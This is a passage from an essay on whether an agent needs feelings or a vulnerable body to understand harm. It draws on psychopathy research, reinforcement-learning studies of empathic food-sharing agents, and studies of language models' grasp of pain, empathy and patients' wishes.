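| Other people's pain in the pictures | 34.6 | 56.6 |

The groups' ratings differed much more for other people's pain than for their own. Participants high in psychopathy didn't need significantly stronger pressure to reach moderate pain, and their skin reacted to it about as much as other participants' did, although the skin measurements were unreliable for the painful presses. Alshukri and colleagues add that people with psychopathic traits may play down their pain to seem tough. The study doesn't rule out a link between callousness and feeling less pain, but such a small difference in their own pain seems unlikely to explain most of their indifference to other people's.

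Psychopaths also have problems that an unfeeling agent needn't share. Levy thinks many of them have trouble imagining themselves in the past or future. One prisoner, for example, planned careers in surgery, architecture, flying and cooking, though he had no qualifications for any of them. As a result, Levy thinks, they don't really grasp that other people have plans which an injury can ruin. A robot could keep track of people's plans without feeling anything.

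Philosophers have looked to autistic people for a clearer comparison. Jeanette Kennett argued that they lack empathy but can reason well about morality, so empathy isn't necessary for moral reasoning. Elisa Aaltola replied that they mainly have trouble working out what others feel but, unlike psychopaths, do share other people's feelings. Semler answers that this doesn't show that sharing feelings is necessary. Both Kennett and Aaltola generalise about autistic people, who vary widely.

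Psychopaths, who have feelings but little concern for others, are good evidence that a person can know what others find painful and not care. The robot that Semler describes would instead care about others without feeling anything. Nobody has observed an agent like that, and studying psychopaths won't show whether one is possible.

### Whether an unfeeling agent should decide

Semler's *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025) argues that there are some decisions an unfeeling agent shouldn't make, even if it judged harms as well as any human. Her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), sets out the case at length. A possible objection is that patients have no reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors, so only prejudice in favour of their own species could lead them to prefer a human doctor to an equally competent artificial one.

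Semler rejects this conclusion because of two differences between people and unfeeling agents. An unfeeling agent could keep a promise because it knew that breaking it would upset someone, but it couldn't feel guilty for breaking it. She also assumes that such an agent has no moral status, so people couldn't wrong it, even though it could wrong them. It would have to sacrifice itself to save someone from even a minor violation of their rights, and people would be morally permitted to punish it for things it hadn't done.

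These differences don't matter for every decision. In one of Semler's examples, Mel's car has broken down, and she asks the mechanic to move her up the queue because her cat is ill. The mechanic has to weigh this against other customers' needs. Mel needs someone to consider her request fairly and fix the car, and it makes no difference whether the mechanic feels anything.

In another example, a military commander must decide whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on an operation that might kill her. Semler thinks the commander should be human. Soldiers need to trust each other and feel that they are in it together, and an unfeeling commander couldn't share that feeling. People would also expect a commander who sent Eleanor recklessly to feel bad about it, and if the commander were a machine, reprogramming it wouldn't satisfy them. A company that spills oil into the sea can pay for the damage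 and improve its safety procedures, but people still want somebody to feel terrible about it.

Semler assumes that the unfeeling commander is just as competent, so the reason to want commanders to feel guilt can't be that it makes them more careful. The remaining reason is that guilt matters in itself to the people who were harmed. This is believable, since a bereaved family may want remorse more than compensation. But the feeling of being in it together seems to depend on danger as well as emotion. A human commander who gives orders from a safe office isn't in it together with Eleanor either, however guilty he feels.

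Other philosophers think that unfeeling agents could take a larger part in moral life. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have something equivalent to guilt if it accepts responsibility, makes amends and changes its ways. Semler agrees that this serves the practical purposes of guilt, but thinks people sometimes also want the wrongdoer to feel guilty. In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that a sophisticated AI without consciousness could be an appropriate object of love, and so of moral concern.

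Semler's own account gives some support to the idea that people could wrong an unfeeling agent, because she says that it would have desires. Some philosophers think that a life goes well when a person gets what they want, whether or not this feels like anything. If they are right, the agent would be worse off whenever someone thwarted its desires, so it could be harmed without being sentient. It would then have something at stake, as the vulnerability-based account requires. Semler acknowledges that some philosophers don't think moral status requires consciousness, but she doesn't try to refute them.

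Semler's case against unfeeling jurors is more convincing. Such jurors wouldn't pity or dislike a defendant, but jurors are supposed to be the defendant's peers. She draws on the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that some decisions are legitimate only if the people who make them could also be subject to them. A human juror could one day be on trial, but prison wouldn't matter to an agent with no feelings or interests.

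This objection would apply even if the unfeeling juror understood prison better than the human jurors did. It also seems to apply to judges. An unfeeling judge might have read Savana Redding's statement more carefully than some of the justices did, but a strip search could not have humiliated it. The men on the Court had never been 13-year-old girls, but they had all been schoolchildren, and a guard could still strip-search any of them.

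Doctors are a less clear case. Semler thinks an unfeeling doctor would be fine for a screening or a single appointment. During a long illness, a patient may want a doctor who feels how serious the situation is, even if this doesn't change the advice. She is open to the idea that patients differ, and that some would want a human even for a single appointment while others would be content with an unfeeling doctor for years. A man who is ashamed of his symptoms might even prefer a doctor that can't be disgusted by them.

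## Simulated agents that see another's need

Semler's unfeeling robot needs a desire for people to be well. In a simulation, researchers can give an agent a desire, take it away and see what changes. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the agent a numerical reward for each action, and the agent learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run.

Yoshida and Man (2024) used this method in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* to find out when one agent will feed another at some risk to itself. Man and Damasio had earlier proposed that engineers build machines with something to lose. The simulated agents are small neural networks and presumably feel nothing, so words like "hungry" and "see" stand for numbers in a program.

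### Sharing food through a mesh

Capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh will sometimes share food when only one of them has any. In the simulated version, an agent called the Possessor has the food, and an agent called the Partner cannot act. At each step, a fed agent has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it gets food. The Possessor can eat, which always leaves it fed, or pass the food, which always leaves the Partner fed. If either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and a new one begins.

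The Possessor's reward comes from its own body. Yoshida and Man give it a "drive", a number that is low when the agent is in its preferred state and high when it isn't. The drive is −ln 0.95 (about 0.051) when the agent is fed and −ln 0.05 (about 2.996) when it is hungry. The reward at each step is proportional to the drop in drive since the previous step, so the agent gains reward by eating when hungry and loses reward when it becomes hungry again.

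Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

- With no empathy, it knows only its own state and gets reward only for its own drive.
- With cognitive empathy, it also sees whether the Partner is hungry, but its reward stays the same.
- With affective empathy, it can't see the Partner's state, but the Partner's drive counts towards its own. The formula is D = D_possessor + w·D_partner, with w = 0.5.
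- With full empathy, it sees the Partner's state and has the coupled drive as well.

### One decision by hand

Suppose the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor eats, it stays fed and the Partner stays hungry. If it passes the food, the Partner is fed, but the Possessor has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry. The Possessor's expected drive is then 0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 2.996, or about 0.346.

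| | Possessor's own drive | Partner's drive | Total if w = 0 | Total if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.051 | 1.549 |
| After eating | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.051 | 1.549 |
| After passing (expected) | 0.346 | 0.051 | 0.346 | 0.371 |

Eating leaves the total unchanged whether w is 0 or 0.5. With w = 0, passing the food raises the total by about 0.294, so the Possessor eats. With w = 0.5, passing lowers the total by about 1.178, so the Possessor passes the food.

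Any weight above 0.1 would be enough here, because the Possessor accepts a one-in-ten risk of hunger to end the same hunger in its Partner. But if both agents are hungry, a Possessor with a weight of 0.5 still feeds itself first, because eating lowers the total by 2.944 and passing lowers it by only half as much.

The table also shows why seeing the Partner's hunger can't help when w = 0. The Partner's drive isn't part of the total, so the Possessor would choose the same action whatever it saw. Planning further ahead makes no difference either because, as Yoshida and Man point out, eating is always best for the Possessor's own state, however likely hunger is.

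### What the agents learned

The trained agents behaved as expected from the arithmetic. Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could see the Partner's state, and their episodes stayed short. Possessors with coupling kept both agents going for a long time.

Seeing the Partner's state mattered once the Possessor had a reason to use it. Possessors with coupling alone handed over food very often because they couldn't tell when the Partner needed it, and a fed Possessor that plans one step ahead does better to pass food whenever the chance that the Partner is hungry exceeds one in nine. Possessors with full empathy were more likely to pass food when the Partner was hungry. In terms of the four tasks, coupling moved the agent to act, and seeing the Partner's state helped it match its help to what the Partner needed.

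The same pattern appeared in two harder worlds, where only coupled agents learned to bring food to the other agent. One is a row of five squares, with food at the right end and the Partner stuck at the left, so the Possessor has to carry each meal across. The other is an open field where both agents can move around, but one that runs low on energy or has an accident is stuck until the other brings it food.

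Yoshida and Man give exact figures for a later version of the row of squares, in which the Possessor sees outward signs of the Partner's energy instead of the energy itself. Both agents survived for an average of 356 ± 29 steps with seeing alone and 2,147 ± 558 with coupling alone. With both, they survived for 2,625 ± 499 or 2,812 ± 368 steps, depending on how the Possessor took in the signs. The margins are 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs.

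A Partner that started at its ideal energy level and never ate would last 333 steps, because it loses 0.003 units per step and dies when it is one unit below that level. So a Partner that lasts 356 steps next to an agent that can see it starving survives only slightly longer than it would without food. The margins for the coupled agents overlap, so it is less clear how much seeing added to coupling in this world.

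### Knowing, caring and being vulnerable

The Possessor with cognitive empathy knows that its Partner is hungry only in the sense that it receives this information. Its failure to help is unsurprising, since it gets no reward for ending the hunger. It resembles a psychopath who can tell that people are frightened and doesn't mind. The experiment therefore shows that knowing about another's need doesn't lead an agent to help unless the agent also has some concern about it.

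Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with an agent simple enough to inspect part by part. When Sanyal cut the coupling, or fed it the wrong energy level for the partner, the helping stopped, although the agent could still plan and act as before. Without coupling, information about the partner can't affect the score the agent uses to choose its actions. Sanyal attributes the lack of helping to this architecture and doesn't claim that observation could never lead to helping in a richer system.

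Coupling wasn't always enough either. Sanyal's agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner at the other. When the two used energy slowly, the agent delivered the food at every coupling strength from 0.25 upwards. It ended with 0.605 units of energy instead of 0.745, and its partner ended with 0.27 instead of 0.02. When they used energy faster, the agent didn't rescue its partner in the time available at any strength Sanyal tried.

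None of this shows that the helper has to be vulnerable. In Yoshida and Man's experiments every Possessor had a drive of its own, including the ones that let the Partner starve:

| Version of the Possessor | Has its own drive | Sees the need | Partner's drive counts | Helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Affective | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, often when the Partner is already fed |
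| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, more often when needed |
| Partner's drive only | No | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

The same difficulty arises with physicians, since even the bad ones have been vulnerable. The helpers differ from the others in the weight w, which stands for concern. The reward is the fall in the total drive, which equals the fall in the Possessor's own drive plus half the fall in the Partner's. The Partner's part would be just as large if the Possessor's were missing.

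Yoshida and Man call a body vulnerable if its condition affects the agent's ability to look after it, so that an agent in trouble has more difficulty recovering. The food-sharing game fits this definition poorly, because a hungry Possessor can eat as easily as a fed one until the episode ends. The open field is a much better fit, because a weak agent can't move there.

The Possessor's survival also depends on its Partner's, since the episode ends for both when either starves. Neither this dependence nor having a body that can fail is enough to make the Possessor care about its Partner, because a fed Possessor that keeps eating earns a reward of zero at every step, so ending the episode doesn't reduce its total reward.

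Yoshida and Man's conclusions are more cautious than those that defenders of the vulnerability-based account might draw from their work. They write that the minimal requirement for helping seems to be "an internalized motivation for the well-being of others". In the 2024 paper, they add that looking after one's own body isn't enough to produce it. Semler could agree with both statements. Véliz would probably object that the number w isn't caring. If so, the coupled agents don't care either, and their helping isn't evidence about what caring requires.

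### A helper with no needs of its own

Yoshida and Man didn't test an agent that has no drive of its own and gets reward only when its Partner's drive falls. By their formula, such an agent should help its Partner. With the Possessor's own term removed and w still at 0.5, passing food to a hungry Partner lowers the total drive by 1.472, while eating the food doesn't lower it at all.

If this agent still had the Possessor's body, however, it would pass the food every time and never eat. Starting fed, it would become hungry after ten steps on average, and the episode would end ten steps later. This is a good reason to give a helper some concern for itself, but only if the helper can starve. A machine that didn't need to eat could keep passing food indefinitely.

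*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) comes closest to the missing test. In one of its small worlds, an agent called the leader can reach an apple only if a helper stands on a switch that holds a door open. The helper can't collect the apple and has no energy level to maintain. When the helper got a reward each time the leader reached the apple, the leader always succeeded.

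Franzmeyer and colleagues were more interested in helpers that don't know what the leader wants. They rewarded these helpers for the number of different places the leader could reach, on the theory that more options are useful for almost any goal. These helpers also learned to hold the door if they looked far enough ahead. But when the apple the leader wanted was at the end of a dead-end passage, some helpers that counted only the leader's next few options blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers few ways to go. Counting options further ahead fixed this, and the helpers didn't need a stake of their own.

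The helper in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) is an assistant in the building game Minecraft. It shares the builder's reward, which rises with every correct block, but it can't see the plan of the house, so it has to work out what this builder wants. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Working with a simulated builder, it built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant.

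A wall of the wrong height is a minor harm, and in both studies the researchers decided in advance whose success would count. But these helpers act on other agents' behalf even though they have no body to keep alive, and the Minecraft assistant also adjusts its help to the person.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence on how much self-concern is useful. Its agents collect apples, which grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Each agent's reward combines its own apples, the other agent's apples and a preference for equal shares. As the weight on an agent's own apples fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the agents did more cleaning. When that weight became extremely small, they divided both the work and the apples very unequally. On this scale, Yoshida and Man's w = 0.5 puts two-thirds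 of the weight on the agent itself.

A defender of the vulnerability-based account can reply that the designers supplied the concern in all these studies, whereas living things must acquire it some other way. Animals already want to end their own hunger, and coupling directs that motive toward another's need. This is an attractive account of how care evolved, but Yoshida and Man didn't show it happening in their simulations, because they also supplied the concern, by setting w to 0.5.

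Yoshida and Man's better argument is that an agent's own drive gives it a ready-made measure of how much another's need matters. Franzmeyer and colleagues had to invent a measure, and it went wrong at the dead end. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) takes a similar approach to Yoshida and Man's. It describes simulated agents that learn from their own experience which events bring reward, then use what they have learned to judge what happens to others.

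### Learning to read a partner's signals

Animals can't directly observe one another's energy levels, so in their 2025 paper Yoshida and Man made the Possessor work out the Partner's state from how it looks. Both agents have the same fixed network, which turns an agent's energy level into five numbers that the other agent can see. These numbers stand in for a facial expression.

The Possessor has access to its own expression and energy, so it can train a second network, a decoder, to recover the energy from the expression. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate how hungry the Partner is. In the coupled versions, the Possessor adds half of the Partner's estimated drive to its own.

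This worked well, with agents surviving over 2,000 steps on average. When Yoshida and Man left the decoder untrained, average survival dropped to 1,628 steps with coupling alone and to between 1,100 and 1,200 with both coupling and seeing. They hadn't expected agents with an untrained decoder to survive even this long. A random decoder may still produce a number that changes when the Partner eats, which the Possessor could use as a signal.

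Of these experiments, this one best supports the idea that a helper's own body teaches it about others. The Possessor's body supplies examples of expressions paired with the states behind them. Learning from these examples depends on the two agents being alike. If the Partner's expressions worked differently, the Possessor would misread them and could not detect the error from its own body. A nurse who groans at the slightest pain could likewise underestimate the pain of an old farmer who thinks it weak to complain.

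The decoder could probably be trained on others' reports too. It needs pairs of expressions and energy levels, but they can come from any body. If the Partner truthfully reported its energy while the Possessor watched its expression, the Possessor could learn the same relation. Yoshida and Man didn't try this, but other researchers have done something like it with human faces.

In *PainNet*, Bishay, Page and Mavadati (2025) trained a network on 200 videos of 25 people with shoulder pain doing exercises. The patients had rated their own pain from 0 to 10. The network, which has no body, learned to predict these ratings from the patients' facial movements, such as a wrinkled nose or a lowered brow. On patients it hadn't seen in training, its predictions were off by 1.53 points on average.

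An average error can hide serious mistakes. *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection* (Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues, 2026) tested another system on 50 patients who had just had surgery. Its designers gave fixed weights to facial movements that earlier research had linked to pain, instead of training it on patients' ratings. Its scores correlated with the patients' own at 0.74, but it recognised only 44% of cases of severe pain, the ones a nurse would least want to miss.

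Reports also aren't always available. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) notes that people seldom tell each other directly what is in their minds, and recommends that a machine with no evidence about someone start by simulating that person with its own way of thinking. This makes sense for a young monkey, which has no labelled examples except those its own body constantly supplies. Yoshida and Man can fairly say that their method explains how an animal could begin to read others before anyone has told it anything.

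This approach is less promising for a robot on a hospital ward. The robot may need to keep its battery charged, but a low battery doesn't make it wince, so it can't learn from its own body what a wince means. Its designers could give it a humanlike face and a simulated body, but they would have to learn from people which expressions go with which bodily states. The robot would then still be learning from patients' reports.

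Wherever the decoder's training comes from, it only estimates someone's state, and the agent still needs a reason to act on that estimate. Yoshida and Man also tested a Possessor with a trained decoder, and so a good estimate of the Partner's hunger, but no coupling, and the agents lasted 342 steps.

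## Language models that learned about harm from text

The network that learned to read shoulder pain from faces learned from 25 patients. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned from a large share of what people have put online, including nursing manuals, war memoirs, complaints about dentists and letters of condolence. This gives them more second-hand information about harm than any person has had. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020.

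Language models learn about harm in two stages. In the first, the model predicts the next word in an enormous number of passages, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. It will do better at continuing "I'd had toothache for three days and" if those numbers somehow reflect that toothache keeps people awake and that dentists can stop it. In the second stage, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. After the first stage alone, a model might follow a plea for help with another plea, because that is what often comes next on a forum, but training on the ratings teaches it to reply.

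Philosophers dispute whether anything can harm a language model. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that crediting a system with competence doesn't automatically imply that it has experiences or a welfare of its own. The tests below don't depend on whether a model can be harmed, because even if deleting a model harmed it, that harm would not be how it learned about toothache.

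A kind, fluent answer is weak evidence that a model understands harm, because human raters rewarded such answers during training. Questions that a model could answer fluently but wrongly are a better test.

### Words rated for smell and touch

Psychologists often ask people to rate words, such as by saying how good or bad a flower is, or how much they experience it by smelling or with their torso. Xu and colleagues took ratings of about 4,442 words by more than 4,000 people and gave the same instructions to four models from OpenAI and Google. They then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of features on which they found no good evidence that the model agreed less.

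| Model | General features, such as good or bad (out of 7) | Senses (out of 6) | Movement (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models could learn from words alone how good or bad something is, which is the quality that matters most for harm. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained only on text, gave ratings of this quality that correlated at 0.90 with people's. The models did worst on movement, and Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because people seldom describe it.

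Pain belongs to both the first and second groups of features, since it is bad and people feel it in their bodies. One of the sensory questions was how much people experience something through sensations inside the body. On this question, GPT-3.5 matched individuals much less well than they matched each other (a gap of 1.84 standard deviations), while GPT-4 matched them almost as well (a gap of 0.11). OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on pictures, and it improved on GPT-3.5 most for features connected with sight. But a picture shows little of what a stomach ache feels like, and the companies haven't published enough about their models for anyone to tell why GPT-4 did better.

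Those models date from 2023. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, gave a small model, GPT-4o-mini, extra training on people's ratings of how words relate to the senses and movement. The training raised the correlation between how the model and people arranged words by these features from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on ratings of Dutch words also improved the model's performance on English ones, to 0.577. The model gained no body or new senses, so much of what it had lacked was information people could give it but rarely had a reason to write down. For example, people rarely mention that they experience a shouter mainly through hearing. However, the training may have taught the model to fill in a questionnaire more than anything general, because its ratings improved much less when the researchers used a question-and-answer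 format instead.

A model can also have information and not use it until asked. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When asked to rate words on 14 features such as emotion and touch, the best model gave ratings that correlated at 0.76 with people's, close to the estimated 0.89 between groups of people. The models also listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as *justice*. People's answers to this task show a consistent pattern, with some words calling up feelings and others scenes or company. Two groups of people would agree on this pattern at about 0.97, but no model got above 0.37. The models listed more associated words than people do, and fewer feelings and inner states. Larger models did better on the ratings but not reliably better on the lists.

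This matters for noticing harm because a nurse on a surgical ward has to realize that her patient might be afraid without being asked to rate his fear from 1 to 7. The experiment suggests that tests with ready-made questions make models look better at noticing harm than they are. The evidence is only suggestive, since a model that lists few feelings for *justice* might still identify fear when a patient mentions an operation.

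### Sounding like an outsider

Some companies now offer language models as substitutes for people in surveys and product tests. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested how well this works. The researchers had four models answer questions as members of 16 groups, such as women, young people and people with impaired vision. They put the same questions to 3,200 people, some of whom belonged to the group in question and others who were outsiders imitating it.

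One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. The researchers compared the answers in six ways for each of the four models. In 18 of these 24 comparisons, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to what people with impaired vision wrote. The same was true in 16 of the 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 of the 24 for White people. When asked for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the faces of people at the border, whereas a blind person would probably have talked about immigration itself. Healthy people make a similar mistake when they imagine life in a wheelchair and think only about the wheelchair.

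Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how people write. A blind woman who posts a recipe has no reason to mention that she is blind, so a model can't connect the recipe with blindness. When the words "blind woman" appear, a sighted person may well have written them. More text of this kind wouldn't help, because it would still lack information about who wrote it. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name typical of the group often brought the model's answers closer to what Black men wrote, presumably because writers sign their names more often than they state their race.

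The models' answers also varied too little. In a hundred answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. When asked about being non-binary, models repeatedly mentioned people who ignore one's pronouns, while one non-binary participant explained that he uses two sets of pronouns. When the researchers made GPT-4's choice of words more random, it started to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's on most measures.

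They ran these tests in the summer of 2023. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, has since tested six newer models on a related task. Each model received profiles of 93,901 real people in 66 countries and territories, with details such as age, work, income and attitudes, and predicted how satisfied each person was with life. Within income groups, the predictions varied 24% to 60% less than people's own answers. The newer models therefore still flatten differences between people, but they largely reproduce how satisfaction varies with income. All six correctly predicted that poorer people differ more from each other in life satisfaction than richer people do. They also predicted that satisfaction rises by 0.24 to 0.28 points for each of ten income steps, close to the real figure of 0.22.

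Sensible guessing produces some flattening. Suppose a hundred people have identical profiles and their satisfaction ranges from 3 to 9. The best guess for each is somewhere near the middle, so a perfect guesser would give all of them the same number. Narrow predictions therefore don't prove ignorance, but they become a problem when someone treats the guess as a fact about the person. A model's guess doesn't replace asking the person, just as the housing officer still had to ask her veteran. Powdthavee didn't test whether current models still sound like outsiders.

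### Kind words from a machine

Models do much better at writing to people in distress. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) collected ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. Five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote a reply to each, and so did GPT-4. In the third of four experiments, 247 people read the accounts with pairs of replies and rated each reply for compassion. GPT-4 averaged 4.08 out of 5 and the crisis responders 3.47. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences.

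This result is impressive, but it is close to the aim of the second stage of training, which is to produce text that readers rate highly. The crisis responders had trained to help people over the telephone, where they can listen and ask questions, but in the study they had to write a single message. None of the raters had lived through the experience in the account, so the study can't show whether the replies would have helped anyone who had.

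In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies about their own experiences. In the first, as Zhao (2025) describes it in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, participants wrote about a recent emotional event and waited a minute for a reply. The researchers told some of them that another participant was writing it and told the others that an AI was, but an AI wrote every reply. People who believed that a human had written theirs found it more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao repeated the study with 272 people and a different model and found a somewhat larger difference (0.47).

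The two sets of findings are consistent. When Ovsyannikova and colleagues told raters which replies came from the AI, its lead over the crisis responders shrank from 0.83 points to 0.38. The AI's wording was still good enough to outweigh the label, at least for onlookers. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, adds that people tend to prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it.

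People mainly doubted the machine's feelings. In Zhao's study, the label clearly affected whether people thought the writer felt with them and cared about them. It had a smaller effect, possibly due to chance, on whether they thought the writer understood them. This partly supports the vulnerability-based account, because some of the comfort seems to come from believing that somebody else has been affected. But that is a fact about the person in distress, like the addict's preference for a counsellor who has been addicted. The words were identical whatever the label, so the difference wasn't in what the helper wrote.

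Another worry is that the replies are too similar. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues sorted empathic language into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what someone said and telling them their feelings make sense. They suggest that models do well because they have learned a template most people like. That template will suit most people most of the time, but it won't suit a man whose brother died under anaesthetic and who doesn't want to hear that his fear is understandable.

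A helper has to ask a person what he wants, and humans are still better at this than language models. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in a virtual psychiatric hospital. The best models scored higher than the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22) but lower for the professionalism of their interviews (3.72 against 4.25). On objective measures of clinical competence, the experts beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 37 percentage points. A psychiatrist who expresses little warmth may still find out, by asking, that a patient has stopped eating.

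### Patients' pain and patients' wishes

Doctors in the United States treat the pain of Black and Hispanic patients less thoroughly than that of White patients, and a model that learned from medical writing might do the same. Researchers found such differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 later models on six emergency cases and 50 others written by clinicians, changing only the patient's race and sex, or the name that hinted at them. After correcting for the number of tests, they detected no difference across 1,386 comparisons. Pain ratings for different patients differed by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The findings about GPT-2 and GPT-3 therefore no longer describe how the models people use handle written cases.

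Human carers can misjudge a patient's pain even though they have presumably felt pain themselves. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of a sample of White medical students and junior doctors held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people, and those who held them rated a Black patient's pain lower.

But a model can treat patients evenly and still misjudge their pain. A model that rated everybody's pain at 7 would pass this test. The models also disagreed about treatment. For the same White male patient, one configuration chose the high dose of an opioid in 6% of its responses and another in 93%. The configurations also differed in software and settings, and a dose reflects caution about addiction as well as an estimate of pain. Even so, the models can't all be right about what this man needs, and none of the cases had a real patient whose own pain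 rating could settle it.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether models adapt their advice to what patients say they want. Basu took one cancer case and one heart case from real notes and added a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then recommended a treatment and scored how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. They acknowledged the patient's wishes every time, and their recommendations moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points. DeepSeek-R1's recommendations always moved in the direction the statement implied, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time.

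Nobody knows how far the advice should have moved. A man with chest discomfort who dislikes fuss probably still needs an electrocardiogram. Basu's study is also a small pilot, and the models scored their own recommendations. Still, advice that moved in the wrong direction is harder to excuse than advice that moved only a little, and making GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before it answered didn't help. Doctors are also known to repeat a patient's wishes and then recommend much the same treatment, and it isn't obvious that more exposure to harm would fix this in doctors or models.

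### Babies and animals

All of these tests concern harms that people have written about, but some people are missing from the written record. Wang and colleagues mention the 37% of the world's population who have never used the internet, and cultures that pass on knowledge orally. A researcher could still ask these people about the harms they suffer. Babies and animals can't answer, so everything a model has read about their suffering comes from someone else.

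The written record can be badly wrong about pain. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with drugs that kept them still but did little or nothing for pain, partly because many doctors believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature to feel much. A language model trained on the medical journals of 1980 would probably have repeated this belief. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a trial on 16 premature babies having the same operation near the heart. The half who received only the usual drugs had much larger surges of stress hormones and more complications afterwards than the half who also received a strong painkiller.

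The surgeons who operated on babies without painkillers had all felt pain and had once been babies themselves, but it took closer observation to change medical opinion. A defender of the vulnerability-based account could fairly reply that most parents would have known better, because someone who winces when a baby screams doesn't need a hormone test to know it is in pain. The defender could add that the surgeons had let a theory overrule this ordinary human reaction. The reply probably holds wherever the sufferer's face and voice work like our own.

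Personal experience of suffering is less help in recognizing harm to other species. A chimpanzee that bares its teeth in a wide grin is often frightened, though people tend to see a smile. Researchers have learned to score a mouse's pain from its narrowed eyes and the position of its ears and whiskers, and they can check the score by testing whether it falls after a painkiller. Hermit crabs have no expression that a person could read, but after a small electric shock they abandon a poor shell more quickly than a good one, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the value of the shell. A language model could learn from written accounts of these findings, whereas a vulnerable body of its own would help it understand harm to a crab only if that body resembled a crab's.

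### Harms that nobody has named

Carmita Wood found it hard to explain why she had left Cornell because there was no term for what the professor had done. Miranda Fricker calls this kind of gap hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when a group has had little say in shaping the common vocabulary, so its members can't fully understand something important that happens to them, or can't get others to understand it. In Fricker's second example, from the same period, Wendy Sanford had been depressed since her son's birth, and both she and her husband blamed her for it. At a women's discussion group, she heard people talking about postnatal depression and realised within 45 minutes that her depression wasn't a personal failing.

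A language model trained only on text written by 1974 would have one advantage over the officials who refused Wood's claim. They dealt with one case at a time, whereas the model could process thousands of resignation letters and might detect that women kept leaving the same kind of boss. But it could find this pattern only if the letters described what happened, rather than giving "personal reasons" as Wood did. The model would also have learned the usual ways of describing such a boss, which in 1974 were more likely to be about flirting than about harm.

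Wood's supporters considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before settling on "sexual harassment", which covered subtle behaviour as well as blatant. They could tell that the first two terms left something out because they could compare the terms with their own experiences. This is the strongest example so far of first-hand experience revealing something that other people's words could not yet convey.

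That experience was of this particular harm, though. The officials who turned Wood down had bodies, jobs and fears of their own, but these didn't help them see what was wrong. A robot that could run out of power would be no better placed to see it. Listening more might have helped the officials, if one of them had asked Wood what her personal reasons were and then wondered why the next woman's sounded so similar.

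Some harms are missing from the written record because they are new. In the spring of 2020, some people who had caught COVID-19 were still ill weeks later. They compared symptoms online, and patients named the illness "long COVID". No model trained before then could have known about it, and neither could any doctor. The first people to recognise a new illness are often those who have it, so someone has to be vulnerable to it. Others can then learn about it from what the patients write, which a model can do within minutes if someone gives it their posts.

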